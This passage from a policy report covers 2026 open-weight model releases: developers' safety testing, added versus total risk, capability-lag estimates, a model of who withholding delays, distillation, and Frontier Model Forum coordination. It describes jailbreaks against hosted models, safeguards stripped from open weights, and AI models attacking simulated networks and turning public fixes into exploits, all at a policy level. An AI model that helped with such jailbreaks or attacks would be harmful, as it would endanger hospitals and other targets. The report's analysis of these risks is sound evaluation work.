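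OpenAI also asked outsiders to review its methods. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17, but METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered five of the urgent ones implemented and the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not reveal them, so outsiders could see how gpt-oss scored but not which score would have stopped the release.

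METR's review was narrow because OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was wise. OpenAI also left out a plausible attacker, one who uses a model that someone else has retrained. A biotechnology company might spend far more than a million dollars retraining the model for legitimate research and then publish the result, which a criminal could download without paying for the retraining.

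The method is still valuable, but the reassuring result dates from August 2025, when OpenAI judged its best released models to be well below High in cybersecurity. Thirteen months later it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High, and that developers would need new methods to keep releasing them safely.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

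Thinking Machines took a similar approach with Inkling, whose weights it published in July 2026. It retrained the model to comply with harmful requests and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tested whether Inkling would help with weapons and hacking. None of the four found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company also held back the weights of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had finished testing. But the company's account of the tests gives conclusions without scores, and Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers.

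Vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 before Z.AI published the weights. Tse and colleagues give the order of these steps but not the partners' findings, so readers of their framework can learn that the company considered the model safe enough to release, but not how close the decision was.

In its assessment of an earlier hosted model, Amazon (2025) wrote that its safety framework requires it to test every release for help with weapons, hacking and automated AI research. The results for Ergo matter because it programs well. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo completed 65.4% of the tasks in its internal software engineering test, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5. In May, OpenAI had reserved GPT-5.5's more permissive security functions for vetted defenders. Ergo's programming score is a good reason to test whether it can break into a hospital's computer systems, since programming tests don't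 measure that.

The French company Mistral, which makes Large 4, another open-weight model in Amazon's comparison, had published less about its approach by July 2025. Özcan and colleagues found then that its framework covered moderating users' inputs but no further testing of capabilities. Mistral had reportedly committed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the riskiest models, including open ones, to evaluate them and run adversarial tests. Such a commitment makes testing more likely, but it is not evidence that Large 4 passed.

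These disclosures are hard to compare because developers still have no common standard. Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Zhang proposes that developers at least specify in advance the skills, money and time of the attackers they have in mind. OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss. If Amazon and Z.AI tested their models against the same hypothetical attacker, a reader could tell whether a better result came from a safer model or an easier test.

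### Added risk or total risk

OpenAI and Thinking Machines justified their releases partly by comparing their models with models people could already download. This comparison measures added risk, the difference that one release makes. A developer could instead consider total risk, which is how much more harm people could do with the model than with no such model.

The argument for judging a model by the risk it adds is strong, because if criminals already have an equally capable model, withholding a new one prevents little harm and denies legitimate users any improvements it offers. But a fair comparison has to include more than capability. Thinking Machines also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit.

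Bengio and colleagues warn of a weakness in this measure that appears over several releases. Suppose 10% of beginners can complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task with the best open-weight model available. Three companies then release models in turn, and each has promised not to publish one that raises the success rate by more than three percentage points.

| Release | Success rate before | Success rate after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
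|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Second | 12.5% | 15% | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| Third | 15% | 17.5% | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |

All three companies keep their promise, but the number of beginners who succeed rises from 100 to 175 in every 1,000 who try. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so the third model passes a test it would have failed if its developer had compared it with what was available before the first release.

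The companies might not notice the increases. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 5,000 participants to detect a rise from 10% to 12.5% reliably, but the 2025 laboratory trial of novices had 153. Each developer could honestly report finding no significant difference. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results were uncertain by several percentage points. They also warn about such a series of small steps and want developers to consider total risk as well.

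Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to periodically review how much capabilities have risen across releases. Developers could compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the open-weight models available at the start of 2026, as well as with the latest ones. The companies in the example could then agree on a total limit of 16%, which would stop the third release.

That rule would be harsh on the third company, which would have to withhold its model even though it added no more danger than the others. It also wouldn't stop criminals from using the second model. Developers can't withdraw weights once they release them, so they would have to set the limit well below the level of risk they consider unacceptable. Some models would then stay unpublished even though each would have added only a little danger.

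## What does withholding a model achieve when similar ones follow?

A developer that withholds a dangerous model can rarely stop others from building one like it. If a rival publishes an equal model six months later, criminals get the ability anyway. By then the cautious developer has lost customers, and honest users have gone without the model. On this argument, one company's restraint shifts market share and achieves nothing else.

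The usual argument for withholding a model is that a six-month delay is valuable if defenders use it to repair software, which is the idea behind Project Glasswing. How long defenders have depends on the capability lag, the time between a hosted frontier model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

### Estimates of the lag

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted models at hacking, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, did about as well as the best hosted models from February. UK AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20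 computers. A successful attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index and checks when hosted models first reached the score of the best open-weight model. Its *Open-weight models* lists the results, including a newer estimate for hacking. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made a similar comparison for GLM-5.2 alone. According to CAISI (2026), the model's general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

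| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
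| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |

The lag differs between fields partly because developers choose which skills to train. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. A company that sells programming tools has less reason to put the same effort into virology. None of the estimates in the table covers biology, and UK AISI warns against applying its own to other abilities.

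The measured lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's measure put GLM-5.3 roughly at the level of early 2026, where UK AISI had already placed its predecessor on the short tasks. The figures therefore can't show whether the lag in hacking grew or shrank during 2026.

### How a benchmark can misstate the lag

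GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On that test alone, open-weight models had caught up, but Epoch AI's broader measure still put GLM-5.3 more than six months behind. Developers can train for the skills that a popular benchmark rewards, which raises the score faster than the ability to attack a real target such as a hospital. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the lag compared with private ones, which are harder to prepare for.

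A first success can also overstate how far a later model has caught up. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in July 2026, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the most capable hosted models. In a separate test of 41 Chrome browser flaws, the best American models managed to run their own code in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found that Kimi K3 had reached a level hosted models first reached in early 2026, but that the best hosted models were still more reliable in long operations.

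A lag measured between past models also doesn't predict when open-weight models will match the newest hosted ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index in June 2026, the same as a hosted model released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not show when an open-weight model would reach that score. UK AISI makes the same reservation about its own estimate, which ends with models from February and does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview.

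For some attackers, a model's safeguards matter more than how far it lags the frontier. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the American models they tested, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal who cannot jailbreak a hosted frontier model may get more use from an open-weight model six months behind it. The open-weight model may also be cheaper. At advertised prices, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

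### What defenders can do in the time

Four to seven months is longer than the 90 days maintainers normally get to repair a reported flaw, but a hospital that updates its systems once a year would still be exposed. In *a year to fix security*, a blog post about Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, jyn argues that AI can now find and fix flaws quickly enough, and that the hard part is getting the fixes installed.

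Security fixes can even help attackers while users wait for them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes, which were already public in the browser's source code, into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases for about $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Defenders with a better model can therefore lose part of their lead unless they deliver a fix almost as soon as they publish it.

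Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks in its staged release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require registration indefinitely for their strongest hacking models. Two weeks is long enough to find a problem with the model, but hardly long enough to fix the software it might be used to attack and get the fixes installed.

### A mathematical model of who is delayed

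A restriction could hold up a county hospital for longer than a foreign intelligence service. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studies this possibility with a mathematical model in which a developer already has a powerful dual-use AI model and three groups could use it:

- sophisticated attackers, who can look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign release
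- opportunistic attackers, who act mainly when a capable model is easy to get
- defenders spread across many organisations

The developer can keep control of access to the model, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish them immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with almost none. Commey scores each policy by its benefits minus its harms, giving later years less weight, and subtracts a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. Other variables include how useful the model is to each side, how many defenders each policy reaches, and how much safeguards deter casual misuse or obstruct legitimate work.

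Commey assumes that, under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders find substitutes at random, independently of each other, and at rates that stay constant over time. A substitute is either adequate or useless. Sophisticated attackers can remove any safeguards from published weights. Therefore, controlled access gives those attackers an advantage over defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. In that case, if the AI model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it helps defenders more, because more of them still lack a substitute.

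If a group needs *T* months on average to find a substitute, the share still without one after *t* months is e^(−*t*/*T*). Suppose each group has 100 organisations, and sophisticated attackers need 6 months on average while defenders need 12. After a year, about 14 of these attackers and 37 of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so only they would gain from publication. All 100 opportunistic attackers would gain, because they have no other source in this example.

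Suppose each defender who gains the model prevents one unit of harm, each sophisticated attacker who gains it causes one unit, and each opportunistic attacker who gains it causes a tenth of a unit. The table shows how the balance between harm prevented and harm caused changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Harm prevented | Harm by sophisticated attackers | Harm by opportunistic attackers | Balance |
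|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 37 | 14 | 10 | +13 |
| Sophisticated attackers need 3 months | 37 | 2 | 10 | +25 |
| Only half the defenders put the model to use | 18 | 14 | 10 | −6 |
| Opportunistic attackers cause half a unit each | 37 | 14 | 50 | −27 |

If sophisticated attackers switch to a similar model sooner, the case for publishing is stronger, but in this example by no more than 14 units. The harm that opportunistic attackers would do matters most, because publication reaches all of them and nobody has measured that harm. If each would cause 0.23 units of harm, the benefit of publishing disappears. Determined attackers may get a model anyway, but that does not show that restraint is pointless, because most potential attackers are less determined.

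Commey's results also reverse if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do, or if the AI model is much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of the paper's cases, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but publication still adds more to attackers' capability than to defenders' because the model is five times as useful to attackers.

The full version adds benefits such as privacy and competition. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, keeping access controlled was best in 18.3% and publishing with safeguards in 43.6%. The share for controlled access rose from 2.5% where opportunistic misuse was lowest to 38.2% where it was highest. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Commey calls the order of the policies' other benefits the most consequential structural assumption. Open weights start with a benefit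 of 0.34 or 0.40, compared with 0.08 for controlled access, and the calculations vary the size of this advantage but never reverse it. Controlled access would probably do better if hosted models brought most of the same benefits.

The assumption of independent substitutes also fits recent events poorly. When Z.AI published GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders could download the same substitute on the same day. The more often substitutes arrive this way, the less a restriction favours attackers over defenders. But some groups that can download a model may be unable to run it. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. A county hospital is likely to have far fewer, but a criminal group with money could rent them. Another of Commey's calculations assumes that the two groups take different amounts of time to put published weights to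 use. In that case, immediate publication beats a head start only if defenders are quicker.

Commey also gives a formula for whether a head start works. If selected defenders finish their preparations at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and publication follows after τ years, the chance that a defender finishes before either event is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

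If attackers take 6 months on average to find a substitute for a withheld model (λ = 2) and defenders get a 6-month head start (τ = 0.5), defenders who need 12 months on average to install repairs (μ = 1) finish in time in 26% of cases. Withholding the model indefinitely would raise that only to 33%, because attackers would still find substitutes. With the original head start, defenders who need 3 months on average (μ = 4) succeed in 63% of cases. A developer can therefore achieve more by speeding up its partners' repairs than by withholding the model for longer.

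### Distillation

American companies and officials think distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, has shortened the lag. In testimony to a Senate committee in April 2026, Toner (2026) described distillation as a common way to create training data. Many people in the field consider it legitimate for researchers to distill a company's model if they aren't trying to compete with it.

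The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from February 2026, distinguishes authorised distillation from distillation that uses covert access or breaks a developer's terms. A company might send a hosted model thousands of hard problems, ask it to explain its reasoning, and train its own model on the replies. It might also have the hosted model grade answers and explain each grade. Honest customers use the same methods, which makes adversarial distillation hard to detect. The Forum's safety concern is that the copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

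That concern is weaker for open-weight models, because users can strip the refusals even from a carefully trained one. The larger danger is that distillation makes dangerous abilities available to everyone sooner. Developers of hosted models also have a commercial reason to object to distillation, since it helps competitors sell similar abilities for less.

In April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would share information about Chinese attempts to extract their models' abilities. They planned to do so through the Forum, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). OpenAI and Google later signed the open-weights letter, which defends distillation as a widely used technique. The two positions are compatible because the letter's signatories, including Nvidia, accept that unlawful extraction from closed models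 is a legitimate concern, but want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of sweeping restrictions.

Dario Amodei endorsed that phrase in the statement Anthropic published in July and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He thinks distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow, bringing them within months of the American frontier but not past it. The companies therefore agree on the principle, but they have not agreed on how to tell a customer who grades homework with Claude from one who is training a rival model.

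In an April memo, the White House accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of deliberate campaigns to distil American models. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy called the claim "pure slander". On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens through millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reported that the companies allegedly spread their requests across many accounts and platforms.

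These figures show how much the companies allegedly took, but not how much it helped them. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who wrote the April memo, argued that abilities gained this way may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weak results in hacking. If so, copying a model's answers transfers general knowledge better than the ability to sustain a long attack. Developers can also improve that ability by giving a model practice on security tasks, as GLM-5.3's developers did.

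Stopping distillation would probably lengthen the lag and so delay some misuse, but nobody has shown whether it would add two weeks or six months. It would also bring American companies some customers who now buy cheaper copies. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that large-scale distillation still needs a lot of computing power, so restrictions on chip exports could limit it too. Such restrictions would slow the training of future models but would not affect weights people have already downloaded.

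### Restrictions on Chinese open-weight models

American companies already use Chinese open-weight models for everyday work. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on the practice, with Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, as its examples. According to the report's figures, given in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

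These three examples do not show how common this is across the economy. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures would not include their use of the models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) acknowledges that much of the use is hard to track. It attributes the models' popularity to low cost, easy customisation and performance near the frontier, and it found no American open-weight model that could compete on price and performance.

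The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American telephone networks adopted because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Dependence is a real concern, since DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. But the comparison is imperfect because Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which the committees themselves say greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. The models could still contain a hidden flaw that ordinary tests might miss.

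In August, while the inquiry was under way, Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

Keeping Chinese models out of a power company's control systems could protect that company from a flaw in the model, but it would do almost nothing to prevent misuse by criminals. The ban on all use by American businesses, which some officials reportedly considered in July and Amodei opposed, wouldn't prevent it either. A ransomware gang could still download GLM-5.3, and businesses such as Airbnb would have to buy from another supplier, possibly Anthropic.

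The chairmen also want the country to build American alternatives. Amazon released the weights of Ergo eleven days after their report. American regulators may find it easier to test an American model before release, which could reduce misuse if the tests led a developer to hold back a dangerous model. But Ergo's weights are as public as GLM-5.3's, so replacing GLM-5.3 with Ergo would not make misuse harder.

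*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that China published its own draft controls on 16 October, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims. The draft rules appear to leave most open releases alone, and customers abroad could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. But even a simplified licence could let officials stop a dangerous release. If China used it that way, the rule would prevent more misuse than an American ban on using Chinese models, because it would take effect before anyone could download the weights.

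## Can competing companies agree on where to draw the line?

A government can forbid a release before anyone downloads the weights, but an industry coalition has only the powers its members give it, and those members compete with one another. The Frontier Model Forum seems the most likely to reach an agreement, because its six members include the developers of the strongest hosted models.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can decide

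The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees pay for its work, members' representatives sit on the board that oversees it, and it does not lobby. Most of the board members listed in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) handle policy for their companies. Anthropic's is its head of global affairs, and OpenAI's is its head of national security policy. The Forum had revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. That can support a small staff that writes reports and brings experts together, but testing every new model from six large developers would probably cost far more.

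Members and philanthropists have also put money into a separate $12 million research fund, which has paid for tests that any developer can use. SecureBio used one of the fund's grants to build a set of 322 questions, some with photographs, on practical problems in virus research. Companies that use these questions can compare their models' scores, but each still decides how to respond to a high score.

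To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to publish guidelines for assessing and reducing risks, support outside research and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The Forum says a company must also show that its safety reviews can lead it to delay or suspend a model's deployment, but each member decides when to do so. Anthropic met the deployment requirement by keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI met it by delaying GPT-6 Astra for several weeks before selling it to subscribers.

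The Forum has come closest to a common rule in biology. In May 2025 it described an emerging consensus among its members on the level of ability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. A company that takes these steps can still release the model. The Forum's membership criteria, its account of its governance and its annual report contain no common rule on when a member may release a model, and no penalty for a member that breaks its own safety framework. The membership criteria also include no procedure for expelling a member.

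### What the members tell one another

The Forum has done more to help its members exchange information. Suppose a gang finds a jailbreak that gets one member's model to attack hospital networks. Under the voluntary agreement of March 2025, that company can send the prompts to the other five, which can test them on their own models and adjust their classifiers before the gang tries those models too. Members can also share details of attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and evidence that a model has gained a dangerous ability. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

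The Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security flaws. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use requests in cybersecurity and biology. In May it added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gave no figures and no example of an attack that the exchange had stopped. The Forum has to keep some details secret because a published jailbreak helps criminals, but it could report how many warnings its members sent and how quickly the others acted on them.

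An outside test gives some reason for doubt. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for less than $300. xAI is not in the Forum, but Google had been a party to the agreement for 16 months. Any information the members had shared by then had not brought Google's safeguards up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

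The agreement also did not help settle the dispute over Fable 5 in June, although both Anthropic and Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, had signed it. It covers what members tell each other, but the dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was and who should decide what to do. The Forum has since tried to address part of that problem with a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on the scale in November.

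The Forum wants to keep its exchange separate from any legal duty to report incidents. It argues that companies will share less if each message to a rival might oblige them to notify a regulator. That fear is reasonable, but a rule that protects frank talk between companies could also leave six of them aware of a danger that the government doesn't know about.

### The director's testimony to Congress

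In testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, declined to advocate specific policies because he thought the Forum had to remain a trusted source of information (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He said the new models' hacking skills should not have surprised anyone. Early in 2025, researchers had predicted that the best models would score 87% on a well-known programming test a year later. Most of the leading models reached about 80%, and Mythos Preview reached 93%.

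Meserole thought one of the most effective responses was to let defenders use advanced hacking abilities first. He gave Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as examples, without saying which was better. He is a director whose board includes the companies behind both programs, so he could hardly have chosen between them.

He was more definite about institutions. He wanted the government to strengthen the existing channels between companies and officials, which he expected to be faster than building new ones. He may be right about the speed, but this arrangement also places the fewest obligations on the Forum's members, since the channels he described are voluntary.

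### Five signatures out of six

Seven weeks later, the members divided in public. By 3 August, five of the six, all but Anthropic, had signed the open-weights letter. Axios wrote at the time that a company's source of revenue is a useful clue to where it stands on open weights, and the Forum's members are a small test of that claim.

| Member | What it sells or stands to gain | The letter |
|---|---|---|
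| Amazon | Rents out computers for any model and sells access to Claude; Anthropic's largest investor | Signed |
| Anthropic | Sells access to its own hosted models | Did not sign |
| Google | Sells mostly closed models, and cloud services | Signed after the launch |
| Meta | Earns its money from advertising; helps to lead the AI Alliance | Signed |
| Microsoft | Sells software and cloud services, including access to Claude | Signed, and helped to organise it |
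| OpenAI | Sells mostly closed models, but has published open-weight ones | Signed after the launch |

Commercial interest would predict that Microsoft and Amazon signed the open-weights letter, since they profit from both open and hosted models. But OpenAI signed and Anthropic didn't, even though they sell much the same thing, which commercial interest doesn't account for. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) points out that Amazon also signed despite its stake in Anthropic.

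Style may explain part of the difference. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as more willing than OpenAI to be openly confrontational, even where the two are not far apart. Signing did not require OpenAI to change how it releases its models, so the split reflects what the members want from Washington more than how they release models.

A company can still be right when it makes a claim that benefits it. For example, nobody can recall model weights once they are published, and Anthropic benefits if people worry about this. A company's interest matters more when outsiders cannot check its claim, such as when it announces that its own unpublished tests found no serious danger.

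The Forum does not lobby, so it never had to take a side on the letter, which has probably helped hold it together. It published its jailbreak scale in November, and *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes statements from executives at Anthropic and four of the signatories praising the scale. Meta was the only member without a statement. Companies that disagree about open weights can evidently still build a common tool, as long as it does not set rules for what they release.

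### The Partnership on AI's attempt in 2023

In October 2023 the Partnership on AI published *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which matched precautions to a model's capability and how its developer planned to release it. A developer picked a level of capability and a type of release, from open access to closed deployment, and got a list of recommended practices. The Partnership advised developers of frontier models to begin with staged releases and restricted access, and to consider publishing the weights only once they were confident they could manage the risks.

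The guidance was voluntary, and developers judged for themselves which category a model belonged to. Meta, one of the Partnership's founders, therefore broke no rule in July 2024 when it published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it called the first frontier-level open-source model. That month the Partnership issued a companion document that spread responsibility for open models among developers, hosting sites and the companies that adapt the models. This was a sensible addition, but it also moved the discussion from whether to publish weights to what everyone should do afterwards.

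The idea has lasted better than the document, and the later schemes by Tse and colleagues and by Toh and Jain are based on it.

### The cost of going first

Suppose two companies each have 100 customers who do security work, and both consider blocking a risky function. If only one blocks it, 30 of its customers leave, most of them for the rival. If both block it, each loses only the five who would rather stop using AI than use it without the function. Each company therefore waits for the other to act, because it might well accept losing five customers to prevent attacks on hospitals, but not 30, particularly as criminals can switch to the rival too.

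Some of the companies' promises now include this reasoning. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks seven experts to grade developers' safety practices. In its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some had made a pause conditional on what competitors do, which means that no company would ever have to pause if all of them adopted that condition.

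All four are members of the Forum, whose criteria still require safety reviews that can delay a model. A company can meet that requirement while weakening its pledge. The institute also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But these offers depend on other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopping together on terms everyone can verify.

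Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+, which put the four Forum members ahead of all five other companies in the index. Three of those five, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, failed. The gap could mean that membership improves a company's practices, or that the Forum admits companies that were already more careful.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral replied that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can choose their own safety controls. This objection has some merit, since a developer cannot monitor a model it does not host. But Z.AI and DeepSeek also publish weights, and both scored higher than Mistral, which came last. The institute's main recommendation to Mistral was to publish a full safety framework, which an open-weight developer can do as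 easily as any other.

In response to the previous edition, Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety and governance "at pace with capabilities" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Seven months later its grade was the same. The grades may reflect the views of the institute and its panel. Several panel members are well known for their concern about advanced AI, and a less worried panel would probably have given better grades. The weakened pledges are less a matter of opinion, because anyone can compare the old frameworks with the new ones.

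Companies that restrict access to their models do not always lose customers. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April and reached a valuation of $965 billion in May, and Axios reported in July that businesses were still paying its premium prices despite complaints about its restrictions. But Anthropic's models also led most independent benchmarks, so customers who left had to accept something weaker. A company with lower-ranked models could not count on its customers staying.

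Shared tests are one remedy, because they let customers and journalists see which company has skimped on safeguards. FAR.AI published its ranking together with a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting only of defences that at least one developer already uses. A company that falls short can hardly argue that any of these defences is impossible or ruinous, since a competitor uses it and is still in business. But embarrassment may not be enough to change a company's behaviour, given that Mistral, DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba did not even answer the Future of Life Institute's survey.

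### What competition law allows

The two companies in the example could solve their problem by agreeing to block the function together. But if the Forum's members made such an agreement, they would be competitors jointly restricting what they sell, which American courts treat with great suspicion under antitrust law. They may be liable even if their intentions are good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that competitors could not defend a restraint on the ground that competition itself was harmful.

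Exchanging warnings is legally much safer. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Forum designed its agreement with antitrust law in mind, which is partly why the list of permitted uses is narrow. Even so, Meserole asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under existing antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. If the law is unclear even to an organisation that set out to comply with it, companies probably withhold some useful warnings.

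Companies can reduce the legal risk by agreeing only on how to measure danger, then deciding separately what to do. The Forum's members do roughly this now, but it doesn't solve the problem of going first. Companies can also ask the government to impose a restriction on all of them. American law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition between them.

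This makes a letter to Washington useful. Four days after the open-weights letter, employees of rival AI companies published another, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their companies had just taken different sides on open weights, but both men were willing to ask for a means of restraint that would bind both companies.

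### Companies outside the agreement

An agreement between the Forum's members would not bind Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek or Mistral. In the earlier example, if a third company offered the blocked function in an equally good model, each of the other two might lose 25 customers instead of five, even though both kept to the agreement.

The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. The leading Chinese developers would probably qualify based on their models' capabilities. For membership, the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months, and the best open-weight models are less than 12 months behind the best hosted ones.

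Lack of trust is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are unlikely to send their collections of jailbreaks to companies they suspect of copying their models. An exchange limited to urgent warnings, such as one about a technique that gets many different models to help create a pandemic virus, would reveal less and might be easier to start.

The British law firm Mishcon de Reya would base regulation on capability, risk and enforceable controls, rather than on openness alone. Only governments can apply such rules to companies that refuse to join any coalition, and even they cannot easily do so abroad.

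### People without a vote

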